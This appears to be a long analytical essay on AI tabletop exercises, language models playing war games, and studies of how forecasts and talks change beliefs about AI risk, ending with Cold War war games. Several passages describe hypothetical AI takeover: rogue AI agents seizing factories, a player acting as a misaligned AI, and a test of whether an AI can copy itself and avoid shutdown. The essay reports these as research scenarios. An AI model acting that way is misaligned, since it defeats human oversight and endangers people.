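Researchers may be able to test this without waiting until 2050. Forethought suggests using models trained only on text from before a fixed date. A model trained on nothing written after 1997 could answer Tetlock's questions about nuclear weapons and borders, and researchers could score its answers immediately. They would have to keep later text out of the training data, because even a passing reference to Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests would reveal an answer.

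## Reports from tabletop exercises about advanced AI

Tabletop exercises let people act out what governments and companies might do as an AI catastrophe approached, which a forecast of its probability doesn't show. Most of the published evidence on exercises about advanced AI consists of organisers' case reports on their own games, usually without the before-and-after surveys that researchers have used for climate role-play.

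### One game from start to finish

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build advanced AI. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe its early versions, which they had tried out at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. At first, players chose their own roles and could do anything. The designers then wrote a more structured version for eight players. Two play the US president and secretary of defense, and two play their Chinese counterparts. The other four play the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Tencent, a Chinese technology company.

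Each turn usually covers one or two years and begins with the facilitator describing the state of the world. Players negotiate, then choose public and secret actions. They might regulate an AI product, poach a rival's researchers or steal its work. Avin and colleagues ask players to be realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening in reality.

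Fixed rules determine whether research succeeds. The game has a technology tree, a diagram in which earlier inventions unlock later ones. Each organisation divides its "talent" among research projects and rolls one die for each unit assigned to a project. The facilitator judges the outcome of most other actions. For example, if the US president tries to nationalise Alphabet, the facilitator decides whether Congress and the courts would allow it.

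In one game, the players made an early agreement on AI safety but appointed nobody to enforce it. A conflict near Taiwan ended quickly because the agreement required peace. Late in the game, Alphabet broke the agreement to pursue human-level AI. This surprised the other players and caused chaos in the United States, which had sponsored the agreement.

In a debrief after the last turn, the facilitator reveals any remaining secrets, and players discuss how well they served their roles' goals, what surprised them and which rulings they disagreed with. The facilitator also warns them that AI may progress more slowly in reality than in the game. The designers sped up progress partly because they could not stage a realistic game in the political world of 2050 or 2100. Players therefore practise for rapid change in a familiar world, which is only one form a long-term risk could take.

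### Patterns in 43 games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) analysed 43 games of a later version in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Three facilitators ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play companies. Each team gets only two policy actions per turn, so it has to choose which problems to address. It also has a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power. The facilitator tracks global stability on a scale that starts at 7 out of 10.

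The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. Several patterns recurred on the way there:

- When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. They told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it themselves until the end.
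- In almost all games, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it.
- Teams often stole AI secrets from one another, and cyber power was often decisive late in the game.
- In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI.
- Governments usually reacted to problems after they appeared, and global stability tended to fall.
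- A few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but at least one party usually broke it in secret.

The best outcomes came when states recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on ways to verify compliance, though even then the ending typically depended on a dice roll.

The evidence for these patterns is weaker than one would expect from 43 games. Facilitators completed a written record for only 17 of them. For the analysis, a colleague who had not run any games gave each facilitator the records of their own games. Each facilitator then listed what they had learned, and the three of them sorted their answers into groups. Phrases such as "in most games" therefore depend heavily on memory, sometimes of games played years earlier. People probably remember a game that ended in nuclear war better than one in which little happened.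 The facilitators had also been discussing the games with each other throughout, so their recollections are not independent.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper, and that the players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. Start-ups appeared in the game only as surprise events, although they were building some of the best AI systems at the time.

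### RAND's Infinite Potential games

The research organisation RAND has run a series of shorter exercises called Infinite Potential. They use RAND's "Day After" method, in which players start in the middle of a crisis and then say what they wish they had prepared. The method predates modern AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* reports on exercises that RAND ran six times in 1995 about attacks on computer networks.

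*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Players act as senior US officials advising the president, and the facilitator plays the national security advisor. In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. Players question an expert and discuss what to recommend. The second turn is set a week later, after investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun to seize factories. Players discuss what to do now and what they should have done differently in the first turn. The exercise takes two hours.

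All four groups wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different culprits conflicted. If China was responsible, players wanted to move forces to deter it from further action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to contain it. They also asked for ways to shut down selected machines, backup systems for infrastructure and a private channel to Beijing. Two groups discussed the public's role but could not agree on it. Some players thought civilians should destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

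RAND has published reports on many other games in the series. The table lists the main sets.

| Scenarios | Games | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | From spring 2025 |
| Two Moonshots (a race between the US and China) | 6 | Published October 2025 |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 |
| Five scenarios, including Business and Civil Society, Cyber Surprise and European Energy | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 |
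| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 |
| Games in Europe or with European scenarios | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 |

Some games probably appear in more than one set, so adding up the table would overstate the evidence. The two sets of 26 both include the Business and Civil Society scenario and cover many of the same months. The European Energy games in the second of these sets may also be among the 17 that RAND groups as European. RAND presents that second set as covering a period when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse, so it is not only about losing control of AI. Girven, a RAND researcher who co-wrote several of the reports, gave an earlier total of 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. For two-hour games, that is about 13 players per run.

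RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic disruption drew on games played by former officials, business and civil society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could eliminate jobs faster than unemployment insurance and retraining could respond. They also noted that income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help. Players disagreed more about how to respond than about these dangers, because slowing AI adoption to protect jobs might let China get ahead.

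In the Societal Warfare games, China spreads propaganda that exploits Americans' anger about AI and job losses, and physical attacks on AI infrastructure follow. The players included former federal officials, academics and law students. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on these games, they struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond. They thought the propaganda worked mainly because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies.

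RAND has also run these exercises with serving governments. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in an AI crisis. These sessions come closer than most to testing the people who would have to respond, although a real cabinet would also be influenced by internal rivalries and elections.

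### Tsunami and the AI 2027 exercise

The Infinite Potential games concentrate on the first days or weeks of a crisis. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game with a wider scope, in which national leaders have to fit human-level AI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. Its designers draw lessons about how countries might behave and how to build such games. The lessons about design are easier to establish, because designers can see whether players understood the rules but can't observe a country that has human-level AI.

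The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its scenario *AI 2027*, and has since run exercises based on the scenario. The exercises and the scenario therefore do not confirm each other. If players now re-enact a race between a US company and China, it may be because earlier players helped write that race into the starting conditions.

In these exercises, a participant can play the AI systems. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 about playing a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of its developers. If a player in this role takes over the world, the other players learn about a strategy they had not defended against, but not how likely a real system is to have such goals, since the player was assigned those goals. A human player is also an imperfect stand-in for software that could run as thousands of copies and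 think much faster than a person.

### Results that the rules produce

The rules of a game can make an outcome common no matter how people play. In Intelligence Rising, several teams often finish the most advanced AI on the last turn. Each team rolls separately for safety, and the game ends badly if any system is unsafe. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70% with one system, 49% with two and 34% with three. Races would then tend to end badly even if every team were equally careful.

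This rule may be realistic, because more developers could mean more chances for someone to make a mistake. But if all the developers rely on the same safety method, their systems may succeed or fail together, and the chance of a good ending would stay near 70%. Playing the game can't show which is right, because its designers had to choose an answer before anyone played.

Other patterns in Intelligence Rising also reflect the game's design. The facilitators found that China could nationalise AI companies more easily than the United States could, but the rules could require extra dice rolls when the US team tried, to represent opposition in Congress and the courts. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. States accumulated military and cyber power partly because the game counted these towards victory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe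 the game as implicitly zero-sum and say that deception is to be expected in such a game.

A single assumption about one country can also change the result. Suppose a US company leads the race and China tries to steal its AI system once in each of three turns. If the facilitator gives each attempt a 20% chance of success, China gets the system in about half of games. If each attempt has a 70% chance, China gets it in 97% of games. Many games would have a clear leader at the lower chance, but nearly all would become close races at the higher one. A report that described only the close races would make them look like a finding about geopolitics rather than a result of the facilitator's assumption.

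RAND's exercises avoid some of these problems because they have no dice or victory conditions. But RAND wrote the second turn of Robot Insurgency in advance, so players' first-turn decisions could not prevent the events in it. The scenario also hid the attacker's identity and asked players how to respond to the uncertainty, so it is unsurprising that all four groups wanted better ways to identify attackers. This finding would be more informative if it came from a scenario that did not start with an unexplained attack.

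The organisers also asked players what capabilities they wished they had, and players could ask for as many as they liked. The list may help an official spot something her government has overlooked, but she can't use it to decide whether to spend her next million dollars on backup power or on identifying attackers. Smith and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to give later groups some of these capabilities and see whether they help.

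### Results that the players produce

In the Two Moonshots scenario, US intelligence reports that China is spending 200 billion dollars to build human-level AI within a year, and then a US company claims to have built it and asks the government for support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that players' existing opinions affected their recommendations. Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up US development or hinder China's, while those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the US lead in exchange for an understanding with China. An organiser could therefore get a different majority recommendation by inviting different players.

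Players in Intelligence Rising also had trouble with some roles. Teams playing China usually acted consistently and took safety seriously, which made the facilitators more accepting of the idea that China might win the race. But most players came from the United States and Europe, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones, so their behavior is evidence of how people interested in AI risk imagine the Chinese government. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one.

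A pattern is more convincing when it recurs among very different players. The four Robot Insurgency groups could be used to look for such patterns, because one consisted entirely of 11 current or former officials and another had 11 analysts and only one official. But Smith and colleagues mostly report how many groups raised an issue, without comparing officials with analysts.

There is some evidence that role-play can predict what people will do. In a 2011 study, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked people to predict decisions in nine real conflicts by imagining themselves in the participants' positions. They were right about a third of the time, only slightly better than guessing. When groups of students acted out the roles and negotiated with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time, seemingly because interacting revealed something that people miss when they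 think alone.

The result is the best reason to take patterns in AI games seriously, but those conflicts were much simpler than the ones these games depict. The researchers already knew what had happened, so they could describe the parties and the dispute accurately. The designers of an AI game have to guess what the technology will do, who will control it and how quickly it will improve. If they guess wrong, even good role-playing will only show how people would respond to a situation that doesn't arise.

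### AI systems as players

Language models can now take part in these games. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes software that lets models play open-ended war games with or against people. It comes from IQT, an investment organisation that works with US intelligence agencies. Models can play the same game hundreds of times at little cost, which isn't possible with senior officials such as cabinet ministers.

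In a study released in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one player used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games. One model was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline, which suggests that the models' dispositions alone don't explain the aggression.

The objective may therefore explain more of the escalation than the model's disposition. If a player's task is to hold the most territory when the game ends, backing down means losing, and the suffering from a nuclear strike doesn't count against the player. A human player with the same instructions might also escalate. Real leaders care about what happens after the crisis, including their own survival.

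To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary both the model and the objective. In an invented example, two models escalate in 80% and 75% of games when told to win, but in 20% and 15% when told to protect their population. Changing the objective shifts the rate by 60 percentage points, while changing the model shifts it by 5. A researcher who tested only the first objective would see two dangerously aggressive models and could not tell that the instructions were responsible.

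This wouldn't make the escalation harmless, because government officials who used a model for advice in a crisis would also give it an objective, and might word that objective just as carelessly. But the remedy would be to change the instructions, and replacing the model might achieve little.

### What a controlled exercise would need

The same approach works with human players. Organisers could run one scenario many times and randomly assign each group to a version that differs in only one way, such as whether the United States and China have a private channel for AI emergencies. In a 2023 experiment with a similar design, hundreds of players faced the same nuclear crisis, but only some groups had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system.

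The facilitator is harder to control, because one who hopes the private channel will prevent a war may rule more generously when players use it. Organisers could write the rules for common actions in advance and have someone who doesn't know the experiment's purpose rule on the rest. Observers would need to record the same outcomes in every game, including the dull ones. They should also decide beforehand what counts as an escalation, so that a vivid ending does not affect how they classify the game.

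Such an experiment would need many games. Twelve people in one game influence one another, so for most purposes they count as a single observation. If organisers split 40 games evenly between two versions, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to almost 90% in the share of games that end in conflict. They would have only about a 25% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%, although a change of that size would matter a great deal to policy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues took nearly four years to run 43 games.

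AI players could help organisers decide which differences are worth testing with officials. If removing the private channel changed the result in hundreds of games between models, the organisers could then run the same comparison with officials. They would still have to check the result with people, because repeating a game a thousand times with the same model gives a precise estimate only of how that model behaves and doesn't show what a government would do.

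## Studies of how forecasts and scenarios change beliefs about AI risk

Organisers of tabletop exercises about AI have seldom measured whether players leave with different beliefs about the risk. A few studies have measured people's beliefs after they debated forecasts, read about the dangers of AI or listened to a talk. Nobody knows the right probability of an AI catastrophe, so a change in belief may make people more accurate or less.

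### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a summary Williams wrote with the institute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge on good estimates.

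Participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the questions within their own group, and later in teams that mixed superforecasters with experts. In the last stage, they saw another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so it used the reciprocal scoring described earlier. It also offered bonuses to participants who predicted others' forecasts well and wrote persuasive explanations. Participants who thought the other side was wrong therefore had a financial reason to convince it.

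The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The expert figures for AI come from AI specialists, and those for all causes come from experts in all the fields.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
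| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Agreement would not necessarily have made the forecasts more accurate. If both groups had settled on about 1.7%, the average of their median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, the organisers could have presented that figure as a consensus. But if the right figure was 0.5%, the superforecasters' estimate would have become much less accurate.

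### Why so few participants changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say the result is puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as probability theory requires. A superforecaster who learns that well-informed experts put the risk eight times higher has some reason to raise her estimate, unless she thinks they are unreliable on this question. The researchers suggest that people instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would not soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and also overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

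This pattern fits the explanation but does not establish it, because someone may have good reasons to expect little change by 2030 and a disaster by 2100. Accuracy on the questions resolved so far does not settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* and its full report found that the two groups were about equally accurate on those questions.

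The format may also have made persuasion harder. Participants had dozens of questions to discuss, mostly in writing. One commented under the institute's announcement that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another wanted video calls to examine the disagreements. According to figures that commenters there quoted from the tournament report, 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many people in that movement worry about AI, and experts outside it might have given different forecasts or responded differently to the superforecasters.

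The institute also surveyed college graduates, whose estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on how the question was asked. The median was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different examples of probabilities. This is a 750,000-fold difference, far larger than the effect of any aid described here. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the wording affected tournament participants less, because many experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Still, a researcher testing an aid has to ask exactly the same question before and after people use it.

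### An adversarial collaboration

To test whether deeper engagement would help, the institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

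Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, where each tried to summarise the other's views. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates of the long-term risk.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
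|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned participants, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The two groups' median forecasts moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean moved away from the concerned group's. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

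Debate explains only part of even this small change. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously since the release of GPT-4 that March. One said they better understood how often other species had died out after humans appeared, and another now gave more weight to the possibility that AI would take control without causing what the project defined as a catastrophe. The sixth gave no reason. There was no comparison group that followed the news but did not take part, so nobody can say how much the project itself contributed.

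### Where the disagreement came from

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: poor engagement, different expectations for the next few years, different expectations for the longer term, and broader differences in worldview.

Poor engagement is unlikely to explain why the two groups still disagreed. In a survey at the end, each group gave the best arguments on both sides, and its account of the other group's case mostly matched that group's own. Both groups knew, for example, that the sceptics thought killing every human would be very hard, and that the concerned group thought nobody knew how to make advanced AI share human goals. A few participants still felt misunderstood, and people may be able to summarise an argument without understanding it well enough to feel its force. But it is hard to attribute the sceptics' low estimates to never having heard the case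 for concern, because 80 hours of hearing it made so little difference.

Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap between sceptics and concerned participants. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers might change people's views. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said such a demonstration would worry them more than theoretical arguments did, while concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

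Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising her estimate above 1%. A 10% chance of believing 1% already averages to 0.1%, even if her estimate otherwise falls to zero. If she thinks a rise above 1% is more likely than that, her present estimate is too low.

The groups were much closer on what might happen eventually. Both thought AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental tasks would probably exist by 2100 (a median of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one severe outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was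 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of their dispute about 2100 is therefore about how quickly AI will change the world. Forecasts over a thousand years have no track record, so the groups' agreement about that period may mean less than their disagreement about timing.

The sceptics and the concerned group based their forecasts on different assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as when humans spread and many large mammals died out. An aid that presents more facts about current AI systems may not change either group's assumptions.

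### Four readings for AI experts

Few people will spend weeks debating AI risk, so it would be useful to know what a short text can do. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and randomly assigned each one an excerpt from one of four texts:

- *Myths and Moonshine*, in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell summarises fears about AI whose goals conflict with ours.
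- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that concentrates on other technologies.
- *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner presents a vivid scenario of the near future.
- A *Wired* article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which did not mention extinction or human-level AI and served as the comparison.

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Afterwards they were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They reacted similarly to the vivid scenario and the *Wired* article.

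The experiment could have detected only a large difference between the texts. Just 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is roughly 0.85 SD or larger. For comparison, the larger of the As-If Machine's effects on attitudes, measured against an expert-written story, was 0.54 SD. Field would have needed nearly 400 people per text to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD. Only about 10% of the people he emailed responded, and they may have held firmer opinions about AI than those who didn't.

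The survey also found that experts who knew more AI safety terms were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation is weak (−0.23 for the most relevant term), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the terms. The 11 sceptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the arguments at length and barely changed their views, which is evidence against his interpretation, although the group was small.

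Members of the public may be easier to influence. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI. Headlines about existential danger increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms, which still worried people more. Participants were assigned headlines at random, so the experiments can show that the headlines caused the increase, but not that people had previously been too calm.

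### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

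*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if AI companies faced little outside interference. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, and the researchers converted each range to its midpoint, so the median jumped from 50% to 70% when the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

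| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One further person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The pattern in the table makes sense if newcomers heard something new and experts did not. But people rated their familiarity only after the event, so part of the pattern could come from how they rated themselves. Someone who found the talk eye-opening might decide she had known little beforehand, while someone who disagreed with it might be more willing to call herself an expert.

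People who chose to attend a talk with this title were probably already unusually worried about AI. AI researchers who were asked a similar question in a 2023 survey, without the assumption about outside interference, gave a median answer of 5%. The audience may also have been unusually open to Soares's argument, in which case the same talk would persuade fewer people elsewhere. But people who start at 5% have more room to raise their estimates. About half of the roughly 180 attendees did not complete both audience surveys. If their views stayed the same, the average change for the whole audience was about 3 points.

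Soares was the only speaker, and listeners moved toward his view that the danger is extreme. An equally skilled speaker who thought the danger was exaggerated might have moved the same audience the other way. The study cannot separate the effect of his arguments from the effects of his speaking skill and the audience's politeness. The surveys were anonymous, but both authors were on stage.

Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares see this as evidence that people had updated their beliefs rather than become confused. But a one-sided sales pitch could have the same effect, because people tend to feel surer just after hearing a coherent case.

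Apart from a few questions at the end, the audience only listened, so concern can apparently rise by this much without an interactive exercise.

### A crisis between the United States and China

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an online post, describes a pilot study of 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half, chosen at random, read a scenario in which China is about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI system. They had to decide, as US president, whether to approve a military strike, and 38% did. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation within the next 100 years.

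| Cooperation between the US and China | Without scenario | With scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centers | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher among people who had read the scenario. The post gives a combined *p*-value of 0.040, which means that differences this large would occur in about one in 25 experiments if the scenario had no effect. It reports no margins of error, but with about 21 people per group they must be wide. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, a difference of 9 points would have a margin of about plus or minus 15. The four answers also came from the same people, and someone optimistic about inspections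 is probably optimistic about a pause too. If the combined test treated the answers as independent, the *p*-value overstates the evidence.

Even if the effect is real, it is unclear whether the higher estimates are more accurate. The scenario is fictional and contains no evidence about how willing either government is to cooperate. It may have reminded people that a frightening crisis can lead to agreements, as the Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow. That would be a good reason to raise an estimate they had made without thinking about crises. But they might have given this one route to cooperation too much weight because they had just imagined it. The study also didn't measure whether they came to think war was more likely.

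### Which way beliefs should move

None of these studies can show that anyone's belief about the long-term risk became more accurate. To improve accuracy, the same aid might have to raise some people's estimates and lower others'. Suppose the best available evidence supported a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. A good aid would raise the typical sceptic's estimate a hundredfold and halve the typical concerned participant's. It would probably also lower the Harvard audience's estimates, though they answered a different question. An organiser who judged the aid by whether it increased concern would misjudge most of these changes.

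Probability theory offers a partial check, because people with consistent beliefs cannot expect their estimates to move in a known direction. Someone who is certain that a talk will raise her estimate to 35% should already believe 35%. When an exercise raises concern every time, either its participants keep arriving without some important piece of information or it is persuading them by other means. Organisers could investigate by randomly assigning people to hear the best case for concern or the best case against it. If newcomers move toward whichever case they hear, their movement is weak evidence about the risk.

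Researchers could also ask every participant to forecast AI developments over the next year or two, then score the forecasts later. That would show whether an aid improves people's understanding of how AI is developing, though not whether it improves their estimates for 2100.

For some decisions the exact probability may not matter much. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. In the tournament, superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. Yet when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. An aid could therefore greatly change someone's estimate without changing what they would fund.

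## Cases in which exercises and forecasts met real decisions

Historians can't test whether a decision would have been different without the war game that came before it, so they have to judge from the records.

### How to tell whether an aid changed a decision

A claim that an aid changed a decision is believable to the extent that it passes three tests:

- The person who made the decision used the aid, or knew its results, before deciding.
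- A record connects the two, such as a memo that gives the exercise as a reason.
- Other causes are less likely to explain the decision.

Suppose an official pays for spare transformers a month after playing a game about a blackout. If her department had already asked for the money the year before, the game may have made little difference. Minutes written at the time are better evidence than memoirs, because people who helped run an exercise may remember it as more important than it was.

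Claims that officials ignored an exercise need similar checks. Officials can have ignored a result only if they knew about it and had the time and power to act on it. Even then, they may have believed the warning and gone ahead for other reasons.

### Proud Prophet and US nuclear planning

In June 1983, several hundred US officers and officials played Proud Prophet, a 12-day game simulating a war between NATO and the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the final decisions through stand-ins, according to *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, a War Room article by the former defense official Frank Jones. Weinberger thought that people would play differently if they knew he was involved.

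In the game, NATO fired low-yield nuclear shells when Soviet-led forces began to break through in West Germany. The two sides had a hotline to explain their actions, but they still responded to each other with larger and larger strikes, and the game ended with half a billion dead. US planners had assumed that the Soviet Union would accept a ceasefire after limited strikes like NATO's.

Paul Bracken, who wrote about the game, says that Weinberger and Vessey then threw out many strategic ideas, including early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack. If he is right, the game changed US plans for fighting a nuclear war.

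Weinberger and Vessey certainly used the game, but little evidence connects it to a decision. The Pentagon blacked out much of the official report before releasing it, and the released text omits the findings and their real-world implications. The claim about discarded strategies therefore rests on Bracken's account. The description of how the game was played comes from Phillip Karber, who helped create it, and the journalist William Langewiesche.

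Formal policy also changed less than the popular account suggests. NATO kept a strategy that allowed it to use nuclear weapons first until after the Cold War, and the United States kept the option of launching its missiles before incoming warheads landed. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the game ended those ideas, but it does not refute Bracken, because Weinberger may have privately given up on them while they remained in the plans.

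Any change may also have come from President Ronald Reagan's own views. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes him as one of the most nuclear-averse presidents of the Cold War and dates his first full briefing on the nuclear war plan to February 1982. In a radio address that April, more than a year before the game, he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

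### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

The SIGMA games, by contrast, have a reputation as warnings about Vietnam that President Lyndon Johnson's administration ignored. The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency ran them during the 1960s. The archive entry for the agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes an April 1964 game in which three teams of about 15 players tested US strategies for an escalating conflict.

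Senior officials were closely involved. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, was invited to play and accepted, according to the file containing the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964). In a Central Intelligence Agency letter included in *War Games*, Helms (1964) told the military that the agency's director also expected to play, on the senior US team. A second game followed in September. H. R. McMaster's history *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) recounts that bombing did not make North Vietnam give up in these games, and that the US side was drawn towards a ground war. In March 1965, the United States began sustained bombing and landed Marines at Da Nang.

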